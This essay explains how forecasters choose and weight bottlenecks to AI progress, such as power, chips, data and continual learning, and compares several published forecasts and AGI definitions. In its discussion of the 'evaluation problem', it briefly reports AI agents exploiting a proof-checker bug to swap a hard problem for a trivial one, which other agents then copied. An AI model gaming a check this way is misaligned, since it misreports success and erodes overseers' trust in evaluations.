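# Choosing and Weighting Bottlenecks in Forecasts of AI Progress

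## What is a bottleneck to AI progress, and what does it mean to weight one?

A bottleneck to AI progress is an input, capability or condition whose shortage slows progress towards a stated AI milestone. Common candidates include electric power, computer chips, training data, and the ability of an AI system to keep learning after its release. Forecasters use bottlenecks to explain why a milestone might arrive later than a trend line suggests. The binding constraint is the bottleneck that limits progress now, so easing it speeds up progress, while easing the others does little. For example, if a bakery has two bakers and one oven that is always full, hiring a third baker adds almost nothing to its output.

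Weighting a bottleneck means stating how much it counts. "How much it counts" has at least four meanings, and the same bottleneck can rank first under one and last under another.

### What AI progress runs on

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms as three drivers of progress. Compute requires chips, buildings to house them, electricity to run them and a great deal of money. Better algorithms come from researchers, who need compute for their experiments.

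A training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model, combines the three. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each mistake leads to small adjustments in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

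The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). It is reasonable to assume that a good chip from a few years ago performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 30,000 chips running for 45 days (about 3.9 million seconds) perform 30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.9 × 10⁶, or roughly 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run for which Our World in Data gives an estimate, that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about twenty times bigger, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since 2010, the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year.

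Anyone who weights compute as a bottleneck starts from uncertain figures. Outsiders estimate many of them because developers often keep the actual numbers private. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an estimate labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and one labeled "speculative" by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models have no figure.

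The other inputs are also growing, at different rates. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year and that better algorithms bring a two- to sixfold gain a year. They estimate that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI. If the largest runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips, their developers must use a rising share of all chips or run them for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

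### Four kinds of bottleneck

Power, chips, data and money are inputs whose supply can limit AI progress. They are the easiest bottlenecks to picture because each has a quantity and usually a price. Money is included because the others depend on it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut spending sharply if today's investments fail to bring in revenue.

A missing capability is harder to measure. The most common example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills and facts in use without losing old ones. Current models do most of their learning before release. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the loss of old skills "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. That does not settle how long a cure would take. Khoja and Hiscott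 (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that AI was already about halfway to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the rest. They wrote this just after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away.

The research process can also limit progress. A laboratory may have plenty of chips and data for its next model and still lack the ideas, experiments or staff to make that model much better. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers about AI that does AI research. Constraints came up in sixteen of them, with compute mentioned in eleven and data in five. One participant called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once AI passed a certain threshold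 of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that research may get harder as the field uses up its easy discoveries, though more capable AI could offset this by choosing better experiments.

Limits on deployment delay the use of systems that already work. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

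Compute falls under three of these headings. Developers use it for training runs, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides it the same way. A shortage can affect one of these uses before the others. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, which Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* connects to a possible shortage of chips, power and data centres. This limited deployment but did not show that any training run had stopped for lack of chips. A forecaster who lists only "compute" therefore leaves unclear which shortage they mean.

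### The same item, a different target

An obstacle is a bottleneck only relative to a forecast's target, which is its milestone together with its date. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepted this point but replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without that ability. The missing ability therefore deserves a weight near zero if the target is a proof of a famous conjecture, but it may be the whole obstacle if the target is an AI that founds a new branch of mathematics.

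Continual learning also matters more for some forecasts than for others. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and argued that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity at work. A proof needs a few days of intense effort on a fixed question, whereas an editor has to remember next month what the client disliked this month. The difference is even greater for medical approval. A wait of three to five years could decide a forecast about how many hospitals use AI to read scans in 2030, but it has no bearing on whether an AI can read scans better than a radiologist in a test.

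This also explains some apparent disagreements. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* names energy production as the real limit because enough money can now buy compute. PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* reports a Google manager's concern about a growing gap between compute supply and demand. Both could be right if one is about data centres over the next several years and the other is about serving customers this month. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning of "AGI" has drifted since only technical papers used the term, so it is not much help as a target here.

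### A small invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI system can hold an office job for a year and learn the job as it goes. The forecaster decides that this milestone needs three things, and gives each a probability of being in place by the date: enough power (80%), enough data (70%) and a method for continual learning (50%). All the numbers are made up. If the three are independent, meaning that news about one tells you nothing about the others, the chance of having all of them is

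0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28%.

None of the three looks worse than a coin toss, and yet the milestone will more likely than not be missed.

The 28% figure assumes that the three conditions are independent. A Stanford teaching model of AI supply makes the same assumption, with the caveat that it is false because more chips require more energy. With the same three probabilities, the joint chance could be as high as 50%, if power and data were always in place whenever continual learning was. It could also be zero, if the shortages never overlapped and one item was therefore always missing. Without independence, 28% is correct only if the forecaster meant the later figures as conditional: 70% for data *given* enough power, and 50% for continual learning *given* both.

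### Four senses of weight

Which of the three items matters most depends on the sense of weight used. Continual learning seems to matter most if we consider only probability, since it has the lowest. With a few more invented numbers, each of the four senses ranks the items in a different order.

| Sense of weight | Power | Data | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of binding first | 50% | 30% | 20% |
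| Expected delay past the target date | 1.0 year | 0.3 years | 0.75 years |
| Gain from relaxing it, for a fixed budget | 3.5 points | 6 points | 2.8 points |
| Share of the forecast's uncertainty | 4% | 11% | 85% |

The chance of binding first is the chance that a bottleneck holds up work before the others do. Power shortages may hold up work next year and end well before 2030, so power can be both the most likely of the three to cause trouble first and the most likely to be in place on the target date.

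Expected delay is the chance that an item is missing multiplied by the length of the wait if it is. The table assumes a wait of five years for power, one year for data and eighteen months for continual learning, so the expected delay from power is 20% of five years, or one year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building. The delays in the table can't simply be added together, because two shortages that happen at the same time delay progress only by the longer wait. Expected delay also doesn't work for anything that would stop progress outright, because there is no length of wait to estimate and the forecaster can give only a probability. *From AGI to ASI* makes this distinction when it suggests that data may prove a "friction" and not a "fundamental blocker",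 provided that more compute can generate more data.

The gain from working on a bottleneck depends on how far it can be relaxed. Suppose a fixed budget could raise the chance of enough power from 80% to 90%, or of enough data from 70% to 85%, or of continual learning from 50% to 55%, since money buys ideas less reliably than it buys data. The overall forecast would rise from 28% to 31.5%, 34% or 30.8% respectively. Spending on data gives the largest gain, although data ranks last on delay. The gain from increasing one input also shrinks when the others don't keep pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that, in AI research, whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how much the inputs need one another, and that extra compute for running AI researchers is worth less if human labour does not keep up.

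Share of uncertainty measures how much of the uncertainty in the final number comes from one item. Suppose the forecaster would accept anything from 70% to 90% for power, 55% to 85% for data and 20% to 80% for continual learning. Moving one figure at a time across its range shifts the forecast by 7, 12 and about 34 percentage points, respectively. Squaring these shifts, the usual rough way to compare independent sources of error, gives the shares in the table.

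A real case of such lopsided doubt is whether AI could speed up AI research without much more compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces this question largely to the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more research labour can make up for less compute. In the baseline model, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024, the two are strong substitutes, so compute need not hold research back. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, puts the elasticity near zero, in which case compute may well limit progress. A forecaster who cannot choose between the models does not know whether compute is a bottleneck at all, but still has good reason to weight it heavily in this last sense.

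Which sense to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how to spend money needs to know the gain from relaxing each bottleneck, while someone choosing what to study next should look at how much of the uncertainty each one accounts for. "Power is the main bottleneck" is true for only two of the table's four rows.

### What a justified choice requires

A forecaster who wants others to accept a set of bottlenecks should give a reason for including each one, a reason for excluding each other plausible bottleneck, and weights that evidence could change.

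In the invented forecast, the first demand is easy to meet for continual learning because the milestone involves learning a job. Omissions take more care. The forecaster can leave out hospital-style approval because the target concerns what a system can do, not how many employers adopt it. For chips, Bengio and colleagues cite analyses in which compute for the largest models keeps growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. A forecaster who relies on these analyses to leave out chips has to explain why power is still on the list with a one-in-five chance of falling short. Slow grid connections at particular sites might be the reason.

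The forecaster should be able to say in advance what would change the weights. If a laboratory showed a model that kept its new skills for months without losing old ones, the 50% for continual learning might rise to 80%, and the forecast to about 45%. Two more years without such a result might lower the weight to 30% and the forecast to about 17%. If the forecaster had only called continual learning a "major" bottleneck, no one would know how far to revise the forecast after either event.

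## Why are unweighted lists of bottlenecks hard to compare with other forecasts?

Even careful work on the future of AI often lists bottlenecks without weighting them. *From AGI to ASI*, which a Google DeepMind team posted in June 2026 and revised in November, is a good example because it is thorough in other respects. It examines how AI might go from matching people to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A summary table names seven bottlenecks and pairs each with a force that might offset it. The table doesn't show which bottlenecks matter most, and its caption describes the significance of each as an open research question.

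### The grades that the table leaves out

The same authors go further in the running text and give grades, which are in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Bottleneck | Grade in the text of *From AGI to ASI* | Nearest equivalent in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | A friction, if compute can generate more | Quality is a bigger problem than quantity; supply after 2030 is unclear |
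| Cost of continued scaling | Marginal or major, depending on how far progress relies on scaling | A major source of uncertainty |
| Limits of today's training methods | A friction if the methods keep evolving, possibly a blocker if not | Part of two slower scenarios, without a probability |
| Research gets harder | "Perhaps only a minor friction" | No entry of its own |
| Abstraction barrier | Could hold any single system at human level | No entry |
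| Evaluation problem | "A serious possibility" | A difficulty in measuring progress |
| Deliberate slowdown and backlash | Plausible, though competition might override it | Mainly a delay to deployment |

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing cannot form basic concepts that people lack. For example, a model that had read only pre-Newtonian science, however much of it, would probably not arrive at general relativity. The evaluation problem is that strong AI systems outgrow or exploit the tests that developers use to train and compare them. In one simulated mathematics conference, an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents soon copied it.

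The mildest grade, "minor", is for research getting harder, and it is based on a calculation. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at about tenfold a year. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a laboratory could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after roughly 15 months. This covers only the thinking, because experiments would still take time. It also assumes that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, which the entry on cost puts in doubt. The "minor" grade for one bottleneck therefore depends on a favourable answer about another, and the table doesn't show this.

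Copying the grades into the table also wouldn't be enough to rank the seven bottlenecks, because "minor friction" describes the size of an effect and "serious possibility" describes its probability. A serious possibility of a six-month delay may matter less than a remote chance that progress stops altogether.

### Two lists side by side

Bengio and colleagues name three things that might slow progress by 2030: weaker economic returns from extra compute, uncertainty about how much AI can speed up AI research, and slow adoption. They are more definite about data, energy and chips, which they cover in a technical supplement. They expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts of power and think that construction under way in the United States is probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. For chips, they cite an estimate that production could support 100,000 times the training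 compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times what the current growth rate requires. They are therefore confident that scaling can continue until 2030 if investment holds up, but they do not know whether it will. They say it is "highly uncertain" which considerations will matter most.

It is hard to tell whether Bengio and colleagues' list agrees with *From AGI to ASI*. One work lists AI that does AI research as a bottleneck, because it may help less than people hope, while the other treats it as a force that counters bottlenecks. Slow adoption has its own heading in one work but is hardly mentioned in the other, which is mostly about what AI can do. The abstraction barrier appears only in *From AGI to ASI*, and readers can't tell from its omission whether Bengio and colleagues think it is negligible, think it is irrelevant before 2030, or didn't consider it.

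The two works also have different targets, since one covers the period to 2030 and the other starts from human-level AI and sets no date. Investment could easily be the main worry for the next four years and a minor one later, if revenue from AI systems is by then enough to fund their successors.

### One list, many dates

Forecasters who publish the same list of bottlenecks may still disagree widely about how much delay each one would cause. In an invented example, Ines, Otto and Mira agree on a milestone and agree that AI would reach it in 2030 if nothing got in the way. All three publish the same sentence: "Shortages of data and money, and the growing difficulty of research, could slow progress." Each has a delay in mind for every item but doesn't publish it. For simplicity, the obstacles come one after another, so the delays add up.

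| Forecaster | Data | Money | Harder research | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 2033 |
| Otto | 15 years | 8 years | 2 years | 2055 |
| Mira | 1 year | 9 years | 15 years | 2055 |

Ines and Otto list the same bottlenecks, but their forecasts are 22 years apart. Otto and Mira forecast the same date but disagree about every item, though only slightly about money. Their disagreement would probably go unnoticed until some relevant news came out. For example, if a laboratory showed that AI could generate all the training data it needed, Otto's date would move to 2040 and Mira's only to 2054.

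Real forecasts vary in much the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to three "cruxes", questions whose answers strongly affect the forecast date. The capability crux is whether today's methods, with more compute and data, are enough for AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly human-level AI would change the economy. The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving once it reached that level.

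People who think today's methods are enough tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs some targeted inventions tend to say the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think the whole approach will hit fundamental limits tend to say the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics, as Sarma and colleagues call them, may expect the technology early but think regulation, reorganisation and public resistance will delay its transformation of the economy until the 2040s or later. Two people can therefore both answer "2040s" when one is predicting when AGI will be invented and the other when it will transform the economy. These positions are idealised, and real experts often mix them.

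Some of the difference between forecasts has nothing to do with bottlenecks. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time adoption takes may explain part of that 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap to how the survey framed the question. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

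The cruxes improve on a plain list because each comes with a statement of what would settle it. For capability, the test is whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, and not just score higher on familiar ones. For takeoff, it is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, though more automation may only keep progress at its present pace. It is doubtful that diffusion can be settled step by step at all. The cruxes also don't include a probability for each answer, so a reader can see where forecasts disagree but not by how much.

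Large language models drafted most of the RAND review, and human researchers directed them, checked the citations and revised the text. Sarma and colleagues saw no consistent slant in the models' errors, but remained alert to blind spots that several models might share. They describe the review as a synthesis, not original empirical research, so it is best used as a summary of published arguments and not as further independent evidence for any of them.

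### What readers lose

An unweighted list of bottlenecks is very hard to prove wrong. *From AGI to ASI* lists a counter-force for every bottleneck, but its table doesn't give the strength of either. A reader could therefore attribute a slowdown in AI research over the next five years to ideas becoming harder to find, and a speedup to artificial researchers making up the difference. Since the list is consistent with both outcomes, neither would show whether harder research belonged on it.

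Unlike an unweighted list, a forecast that gives a probability can be scored once the outcome is known. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. AI has since solved one, as Patel noted in reply to Toby Ord, so these forecasts can be scored if the survey's terms cover that solution. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1, so lower scores are better. The 81% forecast scores 0.19², or about 0.04, and the 30% forecast scores 0.70², or 0.49. One event is weak evidence of anyone's general skill, but if the solution counts, the experts who said 30% have a reason to reconsider whatever they thought stood in the way.

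Numbers also let readers see how much forecasters disagree. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up so much that six years' worth (2018 to 2024) would fit into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. For energy and data, readers are told only that "experts disagree", so they can't tell how large the disagreement is.

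Overlaps between entries are a less obvious problem. *From AGI to ASI* has a separate entry for the abstraction barrier but also lists it among the ways today's training methods might fail. The need to test new ideas in physical experiments, which can go no faster than chemistry and machinery allow, appears under the abstraction barrier in one place and under harder research in another. This overlap becomes a problem when somebody turns the list into a forecast. Suppose today's methods have a 30% chance of failing for any reason, including a 20% chance of failing because of the abstraction barrier. The chance of getting past both is 70%. A reader who treats them as separate, independent hurdles will calculate 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, which is 14 percentage points too low because it counts the abstraction barrier twice.

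Finally, readers supply their own weights when a list gives none. Some will treat all seven items as equally important. Others will judge importance by the order of the list or by the space each item gets, and space would mislead them here because harder research gets a long discussion but the mildest grade. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore read the same list and both feel that it supports them.

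### How much evidence is there for weights?

A forecaster could reply that nobody knows enough to supply the weights, and for some weights this is fair. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but audited the records instead.

To estimate how much compute matters, a forecaster would compare each system's training compute with what the system can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides a common measure of ability called the time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 43 had a public estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

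All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. A forecaster therefore cannot treat the missing figures as a random sample. Costa chose the systems for this analysis rather than attempting a census, so the proportions may differ across the whole field. Developers may also have much fuller records of their own, but an outsider who wants to weight compute from this evidence has only seven systems with both figures.

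Most of the measurements also come from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (about 73%). A flaw in its tasks would therefore affect most of the evidence at once. The scale also changed when the test was updated. When Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An eightfold improvement on the old test would therefore look like a twelvefold improvement on the new one, although with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 18. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting for this might mistake the change of test for the easing of a bottleneck.

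Forecasting models have had little independent checking. According to Sarma and colleagues, single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test alternative assumptions. Weights taken from such a model may look well founded because many people cite them.

### In defence of the bare list

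An unweighted list can still be useful. *From AGI to ASI* turns its bottlenecks into a research agenda, with questions such as how much harder AI research is getting and how much help from AI would cancel this out. The answers would be weights, so it makes little sense to demand weights from a paper that argues for the research needed to find them. The paper also says openly that its list is probably incomplete.

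Leaving out numbers also avoids false precision. If a forecaster put the chance of a permanent abstraction barrier at 37%, the second digit would be meaningless, and some readers would trust the figure because it looked measured. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one, and they recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Governments could prepare for early AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

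This is a good argument against spurious decimals but a weaker one against weights, because a forecaster who knows little can still give a range. A range of 5% to 40% allows for a lot of uncertainty and still rules out 80%. Planners cannot prepare equally for everything, so they eventually have to rank their scenarios, whether or not the forecaster helps. Sarma and colleagues themselves suggest concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Leaving out weights is reasonable when a list is offered as a set of questions, but not when someone uses the list to argue that AGI is far away, because that conclusion requires weights.

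### The least a forecast should report

To make a forecast comparable with others, its author needs to state the target, what each bottleneck includes, a single definition of weight that applies to all of them, how the bottlenecks depend on one another, and what would change the weights. This doesn't require an elaborate model. The entry below is an invented example for a shortage of data.

| What to report | Example |
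|---|---|
| Target | By the end of 2032, an AI system completes six-month software projects without human help in at least half of its attempts |
| Definition of the item | Too few training examples of projects that last for months; excludes a general shortage of text and a shortage of compute |
| Sense of weight | Expected delay: a 30% chance of a shortage × a two-year wait = 0.6 years |
| Dependence | The chance of a data shortage is 60% if compute is also short, and about 23% if it is not |
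| What would change the weight | If models trained on simulated projects do equally well on real ones by the end of 2028, the 30% falls to 10%; if they do much worse, it rises to 50% |

The definition prevents double counting. A compute shortage would make it harder to simulate projects, and so to produce data, but that shortage has its own line, and the entry records the connection under dependence. If the chance of a compute shortage is 20%, the weighted average of the two conditional figures is the 30% in the table (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 22.5%). The chance that compute and data are both short is then 0.2 × 60%, or 12%. A reader who assumed independence would get 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, and would underestimate the chance of both shortages by half.

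The weights need to measure the same thing for every item. Otherwise, the list will mix labels like "minor friction", which describes the size of an effect, with labels like "serious possibility", which describes how likely it is. Forecasters might weight bottlenecks by expected delay or by the probability that each will be the first to limit progress. Two forecasters who chose different measures could still compare their views if both gave the probabilities and waiting times behind their weights.

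The last line of the table describes a test that could change the forecast. If models do well on real projects in 2028, the expected delay from data falls from 0.6 years to 0.2, and if they do badly, it rises to one year. Someone who disagrees with the forecast can say whether they dispute the 30% probability, the two-year delay or the test.

Costa proposes a separate minimum set of details to report about the measurements behind a dated forecast. It covers the target, the version of each test, the exact system and its computing budget, the data that connect the supposed cause with the result, the independence of the sources, and a method, fixed in advance, for checking the forecast against past outcomes. Readers need the five items above to see how much a forecaster thinks data matters, and Costa's list to see whether a test changed halfway through a trend, so a forecaster who takes weights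 from benchmark trends should report both.

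## How should a forecaster choose which bottlenecks to consider?

A forecaster can build a list of candidate bottlenecks from a definition of the target, from the inputs that AI progress uses, or from a theory of what intelligence requires. Each starting point yields candidates that the others miss, and interviews with researchers can add more. The choice of candidates matters even before anyone assigns weights, as psychologists have found that people judge the same cause differently depending on how a list divides it up and what else the list includes.

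### Starting from a definition of the target

If the target is precise enough, a forecaster can compare today's systems with it and list what is missing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They choose which abilities to include using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They list ten broad abilities, each counting for 10% of the total score, and break them into narrower ones with example tasks. For example, "long-term memory storage" includes recalling the name of someone you met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A score of 100% means AGI; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

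Khoja (a co-author of the definition) and Hiscott then graded how hard it would be to close each gap in GPT-5's score. The grade "business as usual" means incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is one on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

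| Ability | Points GPT-5 lost, out of 10 | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Learning anything lasting after release | Standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Slow with images, sound and computer use | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 6 | Keeping track of images and sounds | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Inventing facts | Business as usual |
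| Visual processing | 6 | Reasoning about images and physical events | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Rhythm, music and natural speech | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Finding the rule behind a visual pattern | Business as usual |
| General knowledge | 1 | Popular culture and current affairs | Not graded |
| Reading and writing; mathematics | 0 | None | None needed |

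Khoja and Hiscott use several kinds of evidence to support "business as usual". For visual reasoning, they cite a trend in scores on part of a spatial test called SPACE. GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. For speech and invented facts, other developers were already ahead of OpenAI. For working memory, models could already do with text what they could not yet do with images.

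The evidence is most limited for world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott expected improvement mainly because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, but researchers such as Yann LeCun have argued that more fundamental advances may be necessary.

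Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased this confidence. The essay doesn't show how the grades lead to these percentages, but the forecast depends largely on continual learning, the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough. A model that closed every other gap would still score only 90%, so it could not pass 95% without more than half of the points for long-term memory storage.

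### How 2026 models have changed the gaps

The project website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence of later progress comes from other tests. Khoja and Hiscott reported that models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that require working out an unstated rule. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the harder second version, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That suggests the reasoning gap has largely closed, though that gap accounted for only three of GPT-5's 43 missing points.

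Continual learning has become harder to score. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reports that by early 2026 AI products routinely kept information between sessions, but in a separate store, and the models' parameters still did not change with use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) accepts that continual learning is a primary bottleneck to AGI, but argues that learning increasingly happens in a whole system of model, memory, skills and tools.

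It is unclear whether a separate store should count as memory. An assistant that writes down an address at noon and looks it up at six can pass a test of whether it remembers "the address I mentioned earlier today". Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness, and they suggest that real long-term memory might involve continual changes to a model's parameters. But their example tasks test only what a system does, not how it does it.

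Test results already depend on this kind of support. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which gives AI agents an external memory, treats the third version of ARC-AGI as a test of continual learning. In the same ARC Prize figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that version with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

One careful grader could therefore give a 2026 system almost none of the ten points for long-term memory storage while another gave it most of them, and Khoja's forecast could depend on which grader was right. A forecaster can avoid this by defining the gap in terms of behaviour, such as whether a system corrected in January still applies the correction in June. By that standard the gap probably remains, since Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be a video editor was about this kind of learning.

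### What a definition leaves out

Starting from a definition has the great advantage of fixing the list before the results are in. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several definitions of AGI, notes that the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition come from earlier psychology, so a system cannot pass by excelling only at the few that suit it. It also points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals independently. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues also dropped six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of sixteen. A forecaster whose target is a household robot would have to add some of these back.

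The list can miss abilities that all adults have to the same degree, even if AI lacks them completely. This is because the theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for abilities on which people differ. The list also leaves out power, chips and money, because it covers what an AI must be able to do, not what developers need to build it.

Some entries in the table also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that GPT-5 struggled with visual puzzles because of poor perception, not poor reasoning, since top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one visual IQ test when they received the problems as text. Poor perception could then explain all six points lost on visual processing, three on working memory and two on reasoning. The table spreads these losses across three rows, but together they would be a single bottleneck worth up to 11 points, slightly more than continual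 learning.

Above all, the list of bottlenecks depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester says Astra meets the definition of AGI that the firm published 13 months earlier, though it acknowledges that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months. Under that definition, there are no bottlenecks left to list. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent" AGI has to beat the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers who devised the scale thought AI had not reached that level, and a list based on their scale would include gaps in specialist skills that a well-educated adult doesn't need.

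### Starting from a tree of inputs

A forecaster can also start with the inputs to AI progress and keep dividing them into parts. The forecasting website Metaculus has published an undated draft of a tree that divides the drivers of progress into compute, algorithms and data. It then divides compute into availability, cost and how efficiently developers can spread training over more of it. The supply of compute depends on chip technology and on regulation such as export restrictions, and the demand comes from industry, government and academia. Algorithms depend on talent and insight, while data comes from datasets and simulators.

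A tree like this shows how each shortage would affect the target. For example, a stricter immigration rule would mean fewer researchers, which would slow progress in algorithms. Most branches are also things someone can count or ask a forecasting question about. Metaculus invites readers to add branches and analyse their relative importance, so the draft has no weights.

The draft also shows what this approach can miss. Regulation appears under chips, talent and data, and a forecaster who judged each branch separately would overlook that one government could tighten all three at once. The draft has no branch for electricity, which recent forecasts often treat as a main limit. It also has no branch for missing capabilities such as continual learning, which would have to go under "insight", a category too vague to forecast.

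Writing the upper branches as an equation helps to catch omissions. For example, the compute in a training run is the number of chips times their useful speed times the running time, so anything that reduces compute must reduce at least one of these. Export controls limit how many chips a developer can buy, a power shortage limits how many it can run, and slow connections between chips reduce each chip's useful speed. A forecaster who asked what could lower each number would probably have thought of electricity. Nobody has a comparable equation for research insight, where omissions are hardest to spot.

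### Starting from a theory of intelligence

Forecasters can use theory to find requirements that don't appear in human ability tests or in any developer's budget. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to propose 23 constraints on general intelligence. They include causal reasoning, having a body, and symbol grounding (a connection between words and the things they refer to). Bakshi also took ideas from science fiction, but doesn't count it as evidence.

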